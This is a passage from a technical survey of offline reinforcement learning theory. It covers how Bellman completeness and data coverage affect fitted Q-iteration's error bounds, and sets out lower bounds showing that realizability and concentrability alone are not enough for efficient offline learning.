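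The more general result has a price. Write d for the number of state and action variables, α for the smoothness, κ for the mismatch between the data and the policies, and H for the effective horizon. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues compare the numbers of records needed for accuracy ε̄, up to logarithmic factors:

| Analysis | Use of the data | Records needed | Records needed when d = α |
|---|---|---|---|
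| *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* | New records in each round | κ^(2+d/α) H^(5+2d/α) / ε̄^(2+d/α) | κ³ H⁷ / ε̄³ |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | Same records in every round | κ^(1+d/α) H^(4+4d/α) / ε̄^(2+2d/α) | κ² H⁸ / ε̄⁴ |

Reusing the data improves the dependence on κ but worsens the dependence on accuracy. When d = α, halving the error takes 16 times as many records with reuse, compared with 8 times without it. These are upper bounds from different proofs, with slightly different definitions of κ, so they don't show that reuse performs worse in practice.

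### Noise in continuous time

In the most recent result of this kind, the smoothness comes from physical noise. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) considers a state that moves continuously and receives random shocks in every direction, like a diffusing particle. The learner holds each action for a short time δ. Taking the maximum over actions creates kinks in the value function where the best action changes, and the shocks then smooth them. In one dimension with unit noise, a kink spreads over a width of about √δ, which is 0.1 for δ = 0.01.

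Qi proves that one backup turns a function with bounded slope in the state into one with bounded second derivatives that vary in a controlled way. This smoothing applies only to the state. As a function of the action, the backup has a bounded slope but may have kinks, because the noise doesn't mix different actions.

The extra smoothness reduces the size of the target set. For functions of d state variables with smoothness k, the logarithm of the covering number at distance ε̄ grows like (R/ε̄)^(d/k), where R bounds the size of the functions and their derivatives. A limit on the slope alone corresponds to k = 1. Qi's functions have smoothness 2 + α for some α between 0 and 1. With six state variables and α close to 1, halving ε̄ multiplies this logarithm by about 4, whereas with only a slope limit it multiplies it by 64.

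Shorter time steps work against this in two ways. The shocks have less time to smooth the kinks, so R grows like δ^(−(1+α)/2). There are also more steps, on the order of 1/δ, so each backup has to be accurate to about ε̄δ for the total error to stay near ε̄. Putting both into the formula gives the state part of Qi's bound on network width,

ε̄^(−d/(2+α)) δ^(−d(3+α)/(2(2+α))).

With three state variables and α close to 1, this is about 1/(ε̄δ²), so halving the time step quadruples the width. Another term, (ε̄δ)^(−d_a), accounts for the d_a action variables.

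These bounds apply to a special architecture that takes a whole value function as input and returns its approximate backup. They also assume that the dynamics are known. Qi does not claim that Q-learning from samples converges, so the result shows that suitable networks exist but leaves open whether training finds them.

### Experiments on network size

Direct experimental evidence is older and more limited. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tested FQI on eight small problems whose optimal values they could compute exactly, including gridworlds and coarse versions of two standard control tasks. To remove sampling error, they calculated every backup from the known dynamics and fitted it on all state-action pairs with equal weight. The function classes were two-layer ReLU networks of various widths.

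For each network size they measured how far two functions were from Q*, using the largest difference over all state-action pairs. One was the function that FQI converged to, and the other was the network's direct fit of Q*. The direct fit's distance reflects only the network's limited ability to represent Q*, so the gap between the two distances is the additional error caused by fitting backups in sequence. Small networks had a substantial gap and earned lower returns, whereas function approximation caused little trouble for large networks. Values diverged in only 0.9 per cent of the experiments.

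This gap depends only on the functions that FQI visits, so it can differ greatly from the inherent Bellman error, although Fu and colleagues describe the two as roughly equal. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, FQI that starts at zero stays there and has no gap, even though the completeness error is infinite. The measurements therefore show only behavior consistent with incompleteness in small networks.

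Fu and colleagues attribute the large networks' success to how they fit each backup almost perfectly. On problems this small, a wide network may be nearly complete simply because it can represent almost any function. The experiment can't be used to determine how wide a network must be when there are far too many states to list.

### Features trained to be complete

Instead of enlarging a class and hoping that it becomes complete, a designer can train for completeness directly. Chang and colleagues do this for the evaluation of a fixed policy π. Their method, BCRL, trains a network to produce features φ, together with the matrix M and vector ρ from their test, by minimizing the average of

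‖ Mφ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π) ‖² + ( ρ · φ(s, a) − r )²,

where φ(s′, π) is the average of the next features over the policy's actions. If the loss is zero on all state-action pairs and M satisfies the norm condition, the linear functions of φ form a complete class. In this form the loss is suitable for deterministic transitions. Random transitions add the variance of the next features, which the method has to estimate and subtract.

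Minimizing this loss alone can produce useless features. For instance, if all rewards are zero, constant features achieve zero loss with a suitable M, but they can't distinguish states. BCRL therefore also favors features that vary in many directions across the data. After training, it holds the features fixed and runs fitted Q evaluation with linear functions of them.

Chang and colleagues prove that a constrained version of the method finds nearly complete features if the candidate maps include one that is exactly complete and well covered by the data. With N records, the completeness error falls like 1/√N, or like 1/N in squared units. The other candidates may be incomplete, which is an advantage over running fitted Q evaluation on the union of all the candidates' function classes.

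They tested BCRL on four simulated robot tasks with camera images as input: making a finger turn an object, a cheetah run, a four-legged robot walk and a humanoid stand. For each task, they used 100,000 samples from a policy that performed about a quarter as well as the one being evaluated. They compared BCRL with CURL and SPR, two methods that learn features without aiming for completeness. On some tasks, the evaluation error grew exponentially with the number of regression rounds for CURL and SPR features, but not for BCRL features. BCRL's errors were also smaller overall, and comparable to those of fitted Q evaluation with a full network.

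Poor coverage could have caused the same growth, so the comparison was repeated with 100,000 added samples from the evaluated policy. Half the data then came from that policy, which limits the relevant concentrability ratio to 2. Errors with CURL and SPR features still grew very large. This is stronger evidence that the features caused the growth, but it is indirect, because the reported result is the evaluation error, not the largest error in fitting the Bellman backup of any function in the class.

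In two further tests, Chang and colleagues removed parts of BCRL's training objective. Without the term that encourages variation, the features for the cheetah task covered fewer directions and the evaluation became less accurate. Without the completeness loss, accuracy fell on the finger task. Variation and completeness therefore both seem to matter, at least on these tasks.

BCRL does not yet provide features for FQI, and Chang and colleagues leave policy optimization to future work. With a fixed policy, the expected next value is a linear function of the weights, so a single matrix M describes the backups of all linear functions. FQI instead takes the best action under each function, and that action changes with the weights, so matching the average next features under one policy does not guarantee that the class can represent every backup.

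## How the completeness error enters the risk bounds

Suppose the function classes have known size and completeness error at most ε, and the data contain n records per step with concentrability C. The policy loss can then be bounded in terms of these quantities. The proof first bounds the error of each regression relative to its target, then shows how these errors add up along the paths of the learned and optimal policies.

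### The error of a single regression

Fix a step h and the function f_{h+1}, so that the target t = T_h f_{h+1} is also fixed. Let g* be the member of F_h closest to t. Its mean squared distance from t is at most ε, by the definition of ε. Least squares may return a different function, because it is fit to only n noisy labels.

For any candidate g, compare its loss with that of g* on the same record:

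X_g = (g(s, a) − y)² − (g*(s, a) − y)²

The label variance cancels in the mean of X_g, which equals ‖g − t‖² − ‖g* − t‖². A crude argument would use only the fact that X_g is at most of order H², in which case its average over n records could differ from its mean by about H²/√n. Chen and Jiang obtain a better rate by looking at the variance. If g is close to g*, then X_g is close to zero on most records and fluctuates little. For values between 0 and H, their argument gives

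Var(X_g) ≤ 4H² ‖g − g*‖² ≤ 8H² ( E[X_g] + 2ε ).

Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then limits the gap between average and mean for all candidates at once. The function that FQI picks has an average X_g of at most zero, since g* was also available. Let m be the mean of X_g for that function, and let L be the log-size plus ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Up to constants,

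m ≤ H √( (m + ε) L / n ) + H² L / n.

Solving for m gives a bound of order H²L/n + H√(εL/n). If the class is complete, ε is zero and only the first term remains. The second term is the geometric mean of H²L/n and ε, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, and slightly larger constants on those quantities can absorb it.

Jamieson states the result for finite classes. Write e_h for the root-mean-square distance under the data between f_h and its target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every step satisfies

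e_h² ≤ 20H² ln(2|F_h|H/δ)/n + 3ε.

### From regression errors to policy loss

Let D_h = f_h − T_h f_{h+1} be the signed miss at each state and action, so that e_h is its root-mean-square size. Let V̂ be the value that the learner predicts at the start, which is the best value of f_1 in the initial state. The definition of D_h can be rearranged as

f_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + D_h(s, a) + E[ max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′, a′) | s, a ].

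Applying this equation step by step along the learned policy π̂, which always takes the action with the highest predicted value, gives an exact formula for its overestimate:

V̂ − V^π̂ = Σ_h E_π̂[ D_h ].

The optimal policy π* may take other actions, whose predicted values can only be lower than the best one. The same calculation along its path therefore gives an inequality:

V* − V̂ ≤ −Σ_h E_π*[ D_h ].

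Adding the two lines cancels V̂ and bounds the policy loss V* − V^π̂. The learned policy π̂ loses value only if the learner overestimates along π̂'s trajectories or underestimates along those of the optimal policy.

In the clinic example, suppose f_2 is exact, but f_1 gives treating a value of 0.65 instead of 0.75 and waiting a value of 0.70 instead of 0.60. The learned policy therefore waits. Its predicted value is 0.70 and its true value is 0.60, so the overestimate equals the 0.10 error for waiting. The optimal value, 0.75, exceeds the prediction by 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 error for treating. The policy loss is 0.15, which is within the bound of 0.20 given by the sum of the two errors.

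The learner knows the size of its misses under the data, not along these paths. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then concentrability give

E_π|D_h| ≤ √( E_π[D_h²] ) ≤ √C e_h.

Applying this to both policies yields

policy loss ≤ 2√C Σ_h e_h.

This conversion can be loose. If half the first-visit patients received treatment, e_1 is 0.1 and the concentrability ratio at that visit is 2, so the bound is 0.28. Using the clinic's overall C of 14, which comes from a poorly covered group at the other visit, raises the bound to 0.75.

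Duan and colleagues state the bound in terms of the Bellman error, as 2H√(C·E(f)). This form follows because the average of the e_h is at most the square root of the average of their squares. It is weakest when all the error is in one step. In the clinic example, it gives 1.06, which is more than the highest possible total reward.

None of these steps uses completeness, and the errors add up without multiplying. But the misses themselves can grow, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, where the estimate grows by 20 per cent a step and each miss is proportional to the estimate it has to fit. Completeness prevents this by putting the same limit on every miss, whatever f_{h+1} is.

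Inserting the regression bound, with |F| for the size of the largest class, gives Jamieson's guarantee for FQI:

policy loss ≤ 2H√C [ √( 20H² ln(2|F|H/δ)/n ) + √(3ε) ].

The first part, the sampling term, vanishes as n grows, leaving the second part as a floor. With unlimited data, each regression would return g*, so e_h² would be at most ε and the floor would be 2H√(Cε). The bound's extra factor of √3 comes from absorbing the geometric mean.

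### Slow and fast rates for general classes

Duan and colleagues bound the Bellman error itself, for classes that may be infinite. Their Theorem 5.2, with the constants from its proof, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

E(f̂) ≤ ε + 8 Σ_h R_n(F_h) + 4H² √( 2 ln(2H/δ)/n ).

Rademacher complexity usually shrinks like 1/√n, which is a slow rate. It also depends on the whole function class, including functions far from the target that least squares would almost never return.

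Theorem 5.3 uses only the functions near the best fit. The local Rademacher complexity at radius r is the complexity of those members of F_h whose mean squared distance from the best fit is at most r. The critical radius r*_h is, roughly, the value of r at which this complexity equals r itself. For linear functions of d features, the local complexity is at most √(2dr/n), and setting this equal to r gives r = 2d/n. The theorem states that

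E(f̂) ≤ ε + c√(εS) + cS, where S = H Σ_h r*_h + H² ln(H/δ)/n

and c is a constant. The two measures compare as follows.

| Class | Rademacher complexity | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with n above the log-size | 2H√(ln\|F\|/n) | 2H ln\|F\|/n |
| Linear in d features | H√(2d/n) | 2d/n |
| Linear, using at most s of d features | of order H√(κ s ln d/n) | of order κ s ln d/n |

In the last row, the features have a Gaussian distribution, and κ limits how unevenly any s of them spread over the data. Such a class can draw on a very long list of features without needing much more data. With s = 5, increasing d from 100 to 10,000 only doubles s ln d, from 23 to 46.

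With H = 10, 50 features and a million records per step, the Rademacher complexities add up to 1, while H Σ r*_h is 0.01. A hundred times as many records would reduce these figures to 0.1 and 0.0001. The policy loss scales with the square root of the Bellman error, so its sampling part falls like n^(−1/4) under the slow rate, where halving it takes 16 times as many records, and like n^(−1/2) under the fast rate, where halving it takes 4 times as many.

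The cross term √(εS) shrinks only like 1/√n, but it is again a geometric mean, so it never exceeds the larger of ε and S. Chen and Jiang note that earlier analyses, including Munos and Szepesvári's, had a slowly shrinking term that did dominate and remained even for complete classes.

### The comparison is with ε, not with the best function

A typical excess-risk bound in supervised learning compares the learned function's error with that of the best function in the class. The bounds for FQI use ε instead of the best function's error. Duan and colleagues still call theirs a variant of an excess-risk bound, because the smallest Bellman error in the class is at most ε. However, ε can be far larger than that minimum. In the two-state example with a horizon of 20, the class contains Q*, so its smallest Bellman error is zero, but ε is 50.

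Duan and colleagues prove a bound that replaces ε with the best error, but it applies to a different method that needs two independent next states in every record. With this data, the learner can estimate the Bellman error without bias and minimize it directly. The excess risk then vanishes as n grows, even if the class is incomplete and Q* is far from it.

For FQI, the floor is sometimes too pessimistic. If the classes contain Q* exactly, finite-horizon FQI with unlimited data returns Q*, whatever ε is. This protection is fragile, as a small change to the two-state example shows. Let the rewards be 0.01 in the first state and 0.02 in the second instead of zero. With no discounting and equal weight on both states, the least-squares update becomes

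θ′ = 1.2θ + 0.01.

After 20 steps θ is 1.87, so FQI predicts a value of 3.73 for the second state, where the true value is 20 × 0.02 = 0.40. This happens even with unlimited data. The result has a Bellman error of about 0.15, while the zero function, which is also in the class, has a Bellman error of 0.00025, about 600 times less. The class therefore contains a function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equations, but FQI doesn't find it. Any bound for FQI in terms of the smallest Bellman error in the class alone would have to allow for this amplification.

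### When a larger class pays

Let H = 10, C = 4 and δ = 0.05, so 2H√C = 40. In the earlier construction from lists of models, a class built from a single model has at most 1,001 functions, and its ε may be positive if that model is wrong. A class built from a thousand models has up to 1.1 × 10^30 functions, and its ε is 0 as long as one of the models is right.

At n = 10^8 records per step, the sampling term is 0.64 for the small class and 1.55 for the large one. The floor is 0.69 if ε = 10^−4 and 6.9 if ε = 10^−2. Adding the terms gives these bounds on the policy loss:

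| Class | ε | n = 10^6 | n = 10^8 | n = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 functions | 10^−2 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 1,001 functions | 10^−4 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| 1.1 × 10^30 functions | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The policy loss can't exceed 10, so the two bounds above 10 give no information.

At n = 10^8, the large class is much better than a small one with ε = 10^−2 but slightly worse than one with ε = 10^−4. At n = 10^6 it is worse than both. To find the break-even point, write L = ln(2|F|H/δ), and suppose enlargement raises L from L₁ to L₂ and lowers the completeness error from ε₁ to ε₂. The bound improves if

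n > (20H²/3) · ( (√L₂ − √L₁) / (√ε₁ − √ε₂) )².

Here L rises from 12.9 to 75.2 and ε₂ is zero, so n has to exceed about 17,000/ε₁. Removing an error of 10^−2 therefore lowers the bound only with more than about 1.7 million records per step, and removing an error of 10^−4 only with more than about 170 million.

Class size matters little in this calculation. The large class needs only 5.8 times as many records as the small one for the same sampling term. Even that is an overestimate, because only the first step needs the full class size of 1.1 × 10^30. Using each step's own class size in the sum lowers 1.55 to 1.15.

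The floor, by contrast, is very sensitive to the quality of the fit. An ε of 10^−2 means a typical miss of 0.1 on values that range up to 10, which most practitioners would call a good fit. The floor is still 6.9, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the misses at all ten steps add up and are concentrated on the state-action pairs that the data cover least well. The floor falls below 1 only when the typical miss is less than about 0.014.

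These figures are upper bounds, and the actual losses of the two classes might compare differently. The calculation also assumes that enlarging the class lowers ε. If the new functions break completeness, as when the class for the three-state process goes from one cell to two, the sampling term and the floor both rise, so the larger class has a worse bound at every sample size.

### The discounted bound

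In the discounted setting, the values reach up to V = 1/(1 − γ) and the learner stops after K rounds. Jamieson gives the bound

policy loss ≤ (2√C/(1 − γ)²) [ √( 20V² ln(2|F|²K/δ)/n ) + √(3ε) ] + 2γ^K V/(1 − γ).

The class size appears squared because the learner reuses the same records in every round. The last term is the error from stopping early.

Apart from this last term, the discounted bound has one more power of the horizon than the finite-horizon bound, although Jamieson describes the two as equal up to constants if H = 1/(1 − γ). Its floor grows like 1/(1 − γ)² rather than H, and its sampling term grows like 1/(1 − γ)³ rather than H².

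Chen and Jiang's proof explains the extra power of 1/(1 − γ). The errors from successive rounds accumulate in the distance between the last function f_K and Q*, which contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The learner then acts greedily on f_K at every step, and each decision can lose value because of that distance, which contributes a second factor. In the finite-horizon algorithm, each f_h guides only the decision at step h, so its error enters the telescoping sum once per path. A discounted learner could get a similar sum by acting on f_K at the first step, f_{K−1} at the next and so on, but it would have to store all the functions.

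With γ = 0.9, C = 4, δ = 0.05, 94 rounds and the class of 1,001 functions, a dataset of 10^8 records gives a sampling term of 8.4. The floor is 6.9 when ε = 10^−4. Their sum, about 15.3, exceeds the largest possible loss of 10, whereas the finite-horizon bound was 1.3 with the same class, ε and number of records per step.

If the class is complete, Chen and Jiang find that a loss of at most ε̄V takes on the order of

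C ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε̄² (1 − γ)⁴ )

records. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000, even though the target ε̄V is ten times larger in absolute terms.

### Weaker coverage makes the error more expensive

The policy-loss bounds contain √ε because ε is a squared quantity, so the loss grows linearly in the typical miss, √ε. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with the result that this linear growth can't be improved in general, even if the data cover the whole state space.

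Golowich and Moitra study data that cover much less. They consider linear functions of d known features and compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover well. Their coverage condition requires only that the comparison policy's average feature vector at each step lie in directions that the data explore. They measure the inherent Bellman error ε_BE without squaring, and require the best fit to be within ε_BE/2 of the backup at every state and action. An ε_BE of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an ε of at most 0.000025.

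Their algorithm, which is not FQI, returns a policy whose expected shortfall against the comparison policy is at most

(coverage parameter) × (polynomial in d and H) × ( √ε_BE + 1/√n ).

Golowich and Moitra also prove that no offline algorithm can improve on √ε_BE in general. For ε_BE = 0.01, √ε_BE is 0.1, whereas linear growth would give 0.01. In terms of the squared error ε, the loss grows like ε^(1/4) instead of ε^(1/2). They warn that square roots in some other papers appear only because those papers define the error as a squared quantity.

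The lower bound uses a two-step problem, and two actions are enough to show the idea. At the last step, the data determine how the reward depends on one feature but not how it depends on another. The unknown feature is 1 for one action and −1 for the other. The known feature is just above 1 for one action and just below 1 for the other, a difference of ε_BE. An inherent Bellman error of ε_BE permits a small change in these features that reverses which action looks better.

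A learner that maximizes the known part of the reward picks the action with the slightly higher known feature. If the unknown part lowers that action's reward, the learner earns almost nothing. The comparison policy chooses between the two actions at random, so the unknown feature cancels and the policy earns 1. Its average feature vector lies exactly in the direction that the data cover, so the policy counts as well covered even though neither action is covered individually.

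The learner could also choose at random and lose only about ε_BE. To prevent this, the construction adds a sequence of states in which the gap between the known features gradually widens, up to about √ε_BE. Where the gap is widest, choosing at random loses about √ε_BE, so the learner should pick the better action. But neighbouring states differ so little that the learner can't safely behave very differently in them. It must therefore randomize too much at one end of the sequence or too little at the other, and either way it loses on the order of √ε_BE on some process in the family.

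The algorithm makes the same compromise by adding random noise of size σ to the weights before choosing the best action, so that small changes in the features change its behavior only gradually. For small σ, the backups under such a policy are linear up to an error of order ε_BE/σ, while the noise adds a loss of about σ, and the two balance at σ = √ε_BE.

This result does not contradict the linear growth for FQI. Concentrability requires the data to contain each action that any policy might take, which would reveal the unknown feature. The lower bound shows that replacing this requirement with coverage of one policy's average features leads to additional error that more data can't remove. It uses a comparison policy that is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether linear growth is possible when the comparison is with the optimal policy. In online learning, where the learner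 collects its own data, linear growth is possible.

### Average reward

Some tasks, such as keeping a queue short, have no end and no reason to discount future rewards. A policy's value is then its long-run average reward per step. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* gives the first sample bounds for FQI in this setting that allow general function classes and assume little about the process, mainly that the best achievable average doesn't depend on the starting state.

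Without discounting, old errors don't fade, and even exact value iteration may fail to produce a good policy. The paper's algorithm, Anchored FQI, therefore shrinks the fitted function toward zero after round k by the factor k/(k + 2). If every round misses its target by at most e, and q is the root-mean-square size of the optimal value function under the data, the loss in average reward after K rounds is at most

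√C · 8q/(K + 2) + √C · 2Ke/3.

More rounds reduce the first term but increase the second. To reduce the first term to a target ε̄, the paper sets K to about 18√C q/ε̄. The completeness error then adds at most 3K√(Cε) to the loss. The paper defines the inherent Bellman error without squaring, but its regression bound adds this error to a squared distance, so here it corresponds to the squared ε.

Substituting K turns the bound into ε̄ + 54Cq√ε/ε̄, and the best choice of ε̄ makes it 2√(54Cq) · ε^(1/4). Golowich and Moitra's bound has the same fourth-root dependence, but here it has a different cause and appears despite full coverage. Even with a typical miss of √ε = 0.0001 per round, the bound is 0.29 when C = 4 and q = 1. The paper does not show that this dependence is unavoidable.

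The same balance determines how much data a complete class needs. The number of rounds is of order 1/ε̄, so each miss must be of order ε̄² and its square of order ε̄⁴. With independent records, the squared miss shrinks like 1/n, so about 1/ε̄⁴ records would suffice if the range of the functions stayed fixed. In the basic algorithm, the range grows with every round, which raises the requirement to 1/ε̄⁶. A second version subtracts the midpoint of each function's range. This keeps the values bounded without changing the greedy policy, and reduces the requirement to 1/ε̄⁴.

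If the records come from one long run of the process, they depend on one another, and the paper's regression bound shrinks only like 1/√n. The number of records needed then grows like 1/ε̄¹² for the basic algorithm and 1/ε̄⁸ for the version with the midpoint removed. Halving the target loss therefore requires 4,096 and 256 times as many records, respectively, compared with 64 and 16 times as many when the records are independent.

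## What cannot be learned when completeness is dropped

FQI can fail badly when its function class is incomplete, but another algorithm may still solve the same problem. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, FQI's estimate grows at every step even though the class contains the true value function, which is zero. A different method finds the true function by choosing the θ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between each state's value and its label, where both depend on θ. With γ = 1, this sum is (θ − 2θ)² + (2θ − 2θ)² = θ², which is smallest at θ = 0.

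This works because the transitions in the example are deterministic. With random transitions, the average of this naive loss is

E(f) + (1/H) Σ_h E[ Var( max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′, a′) | s, a ) ].

The second term is the variance that biases a joint fit of all the steps. In the clinic, it is the penalty of 0.0525 on treated patients. The main question is whether a better algorithm could avoid this bias, or whether the problem itself requires an assumption like completeness.

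### Two next states per record

Suppose each record contains two independent next states, s′ and s″, drawn from the same state and action. Let V_f(s) be the best value of f in state s. Then ½(V_f(s′) − V_f(s″))² equals the unwanted variance on average, so subtracting it removes the bias. If the clinic could observe two independent outcomes for each treated patient, they would differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. When they differ, half the squared difference in value is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so the average is 0.42 × 0.125 = 0.0525, which equals the penalty.

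Duan and colleagues minimize the corrected loss over all steps at once. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for some constant c,

E(f̂) ≤ min E(f) + cH² √( ln(1/δ)/n ) + c Σ_h [ R_n(F_h) + R_n(V_{F_{h+1}}) ],

where V_{F_{h+1}} is the set of functions V_f for f in F_{h+1}. The theorem assumes nothing about the process, the data distribution or the fit between the class and its backups. If the class has only two functions per step, the excess risk shrinks like 1/√n however many states there are. If the class also contains Q*, the smallest Bellman error is zero, and a finite concentrability coefficient turns the small Bellman error into a small policy loss. With this kind of data, realizability and coverage are therefore enough.

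Chen and Jiang point out that only certain simulated environments allow several samples from the same state. A clinic, for example, cannot send a patient back to the first visit and observe a second outcome.

### Two candidate functions and one next state

With a single next state per record, Duan and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a comparable guarantee. For any algorithm, any number of states S and any sample size n, there is a process with one action and a class of two functions for which

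E[ E(f̂) ] ≥ min E(f) + c · min( 1, √S/n ).

The outer expectation is over the data, and c is again a constant. In supervised learning, choosing between two functions would not become harder as the number of inputs grew.

In the construction, every episode starts in the same state, moves to one of S middle states at random, and ends in one of four final states. Each final state has two labels, j and k, each either +1 or −1. Each middle state has a hidden sign. There are two possible worlds. In one, the final state's label k matches the middle state's sign with probability (1 + b)/2, for some small b, and j is a fair coin flip. In the other, the product jk matches the sign with that probability, and k on its own is a fair coin flip.

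One candidate function gives a final state the value 1 if k = 1 and 0 otherwise. The other uses jk in place of k. Both assign 1/2 to every middle state. In the world where k is biased toward the hidden sign, the first candidate's average value at the next state is 1/2 + b/2 or 1/2 − b/2, so its middle-state value differs from its backup by b/2. The second candidate's average is exactly 1/2, so it has no error at this step. In the other world, the second candidate has the error and the first does not.

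One record from a middle state does not help the learner choose between the two worlds, because the state's sign is unknown and, averaged over both signs, the four final states are equally likely in either world. Two records from the same middle state are informative, because their k labels agree with probability (1 + b²)/2 in one world and 1/2 in the other. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/b⁴ pairs. With S middle states, n records contain about n²/(2S) pairs that share a middle state, so n must be of order √S/b². With b = 0.2 and a trillion middle states, that is about 25 million records. If each record had two next states, it would supply a pair by itself, and on the order of 625 records would be enough.

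The lower bound holds even with C = 1 and a data distribution known to the learner, but it applies only to minimizing the Bellman error. Neither candidate matches the rewards at the last step, so both have a Bellman error of at least 1/6 and the class does not contain Q*. There is also no policy loss, because there is only one action. The result leaves open whether a learner whose class does contain Q* can find a good policy.

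### The conjecture of 2019

Chen and Jiang had conjectured two years earlier that realizability and concentrability are not enough for an efficient algorithm to exist. They call an algorithm efficient if the number of records it needs is at most polynomial in C, in the log-size of the class, in the effective horizon and in the inverse of the desired accuracy, and does not depend on the number of states. They could not prove the conjecture, but they showed that two natural ways of proving it could not work.

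Statisticians usually prove that a problem is hard by hiding the true process in a large family of models. But if the family has M members, a learner who knows it can list the Q* of every member and the backups of these functions under every member. The list of backups has at most M² functions, so its log-size is at most 2 ln M, and it contains everything that completeness would require. Chen and Jiang show that a learner with such a list needs only about as many records as FQI does with a complete class of M functions, a number that grows with ln M. A family of exponential size is therefore too small to prove hardness, because ln M itself has to be enormous.

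The other approach, from Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, uses only a few states, but the learner is given just the values that functions in the class assign to each state. Their example, in which the class lacks Q*, shows that data may not determine a function's Bellman error. Chen and Jiang find that this restriction makes learning little harder if the class contains Q*. States that look identical to the learner then have the same Q*, so it can safely merge them, and with evenly spread data it needs a number of records polynomial in the number of states. A proof of the conjecture would therefore need a very large state space.

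### The proof

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem covers discounted processes with S states, two actions and γ between 1/2 and 1. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16. The function class has two members and contains the value function of every policy, not only Q*. Even so, any algorithm given fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) records has an expected policy loss of at least a constant fraction of 1/(1 − γ) on some process in the family.

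The argument needs only three steps, so discounting can be left out. At the start, the learner chooses between a safe action with a known reward of 3/8 and a risky action. The risky action leads to a random state in a hidden subset of the middle states. Foster and colleagues call the states in this subset planted. From a planted state, the process moves to final state X, with reward 1, or to Y, with reward 0. No policy reaches the other middle states, which lead to Z or Y. Actions after the first have no effect.

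The process is one of two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from any other middle state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the risky action | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of middle-state records that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of middle-state records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
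| Share of middle-state records that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The safe action is better in type 1 and the risky one in type 2, and the wrong choice lowers the value by 1/8. The data cover all middle states evenly, whether or not they are planted, and the last three rows show that the overall frequencies of the final states are the same in both types. The reward at Z would reveal the type, but no record starts at Z. Concentrability doesn't require such a record, because no policy reaches Z.

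The function class does not help either. In type 1, a planted state is worth 1/4 × 1 and any other middle state is worth 3/4 × 1/3, so both are worth 1/4. In type 2, both are worth 1/2. Within each type, the value function is therefore the same for every choice of planted states, so two functions cover the whole family. The number of possible planted subsets grows exponentially with the number of states S, so ln M is proportional to S, as Chen and Jiang's argument requires.

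To identify the type, the learner needs two records that share a middle state. In the first, the risky action leads to that state, so the state must be planted. The second starts from the same state and so shows what planted states lead to. In Foster and colleagues' data, 1 record in 16 contains the risky action and half start in a middle state. With a trillion middle states and 100,000 records, the expected number of such pairs is 6,250 × 50,000/10^12, or about 0.0003. With 100 million records it is about 300, which is plenty. On the order of √S records are therefore enough on this family, so the S^(1/3) bound may not be the exact requirement. Either way, the number of records required grows without limit as the state space grows, while C and the class stay the same.

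A learner that could experiment online could identify the type with more than 95 per cent probability by trying the risky action about a hundred times and checking whether the average reward was closer to 1/4 or 1/2. Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap between online and offline learning can be arbitrarily large. The gap exists even for linear functions of two features, because the two functions in the class can serve as the features. Evaluating one fixed policy offline is just as hard, because the value of always taking the risky action is enough to identify the type.

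The two-function class is far from complete. Under a type 2 process, the backup of the type 1 function is 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at the other middle states, so a class that is complete for every process in the family needs a different function for each possible planted subset. With 1,000 middle states, a quarter of them planted, the natural log of the class size is about 560, compared with 0.7 for two functions. FQI's guarantee would apply to such a class without contradiction, because it would require many more records for a class that large.

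### Data that real policies produce

This construction is difficult because the data include records of states that no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable states, every middle-state record would start from a planted state, and the learner could identify the type from the frequency of X. The extra records are harmful because the learner can't tell which ones to ignore.

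The problem remains even when the data contain only reachable states, as logs of real behaviour do. Foster and colleagues' second theorem proves this for data from a mixture of policies. Its construction stacks L layers of middle states, because if the unplanted states were simply made reachable, policies would reach Z too, and its reward would appear in the data. The risky action leads to each layer about half as often as to the one before it. Unplanted states lead to planted states in the next layer, and only unplanted states in the last layer lead to Z. The probability of reaching Z is then of order 2^(−L), so the data can include Z just as rarely and still satisfy concentrability. Every state in the data is reachable, but the data overrepresent those that policies seldom visit.

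Any algorithm then needs at least a constant times

min( S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) )

records, for any C of at least 64. This is weaker than the first theorem when coverage is good or the horizon is short. For C = 64, the middle term is only 4. It reaches a million at C = 640, and the last term does so at γ = 0.95. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in all the usual quantities, but it does not show that a short problem with well-covered, policy-generated data is hard. Both theorems also assume separate transitions. In 2021, Foster and colleagues left open whether access to complete trajectories would help.

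### Lower bounds that drop coverage

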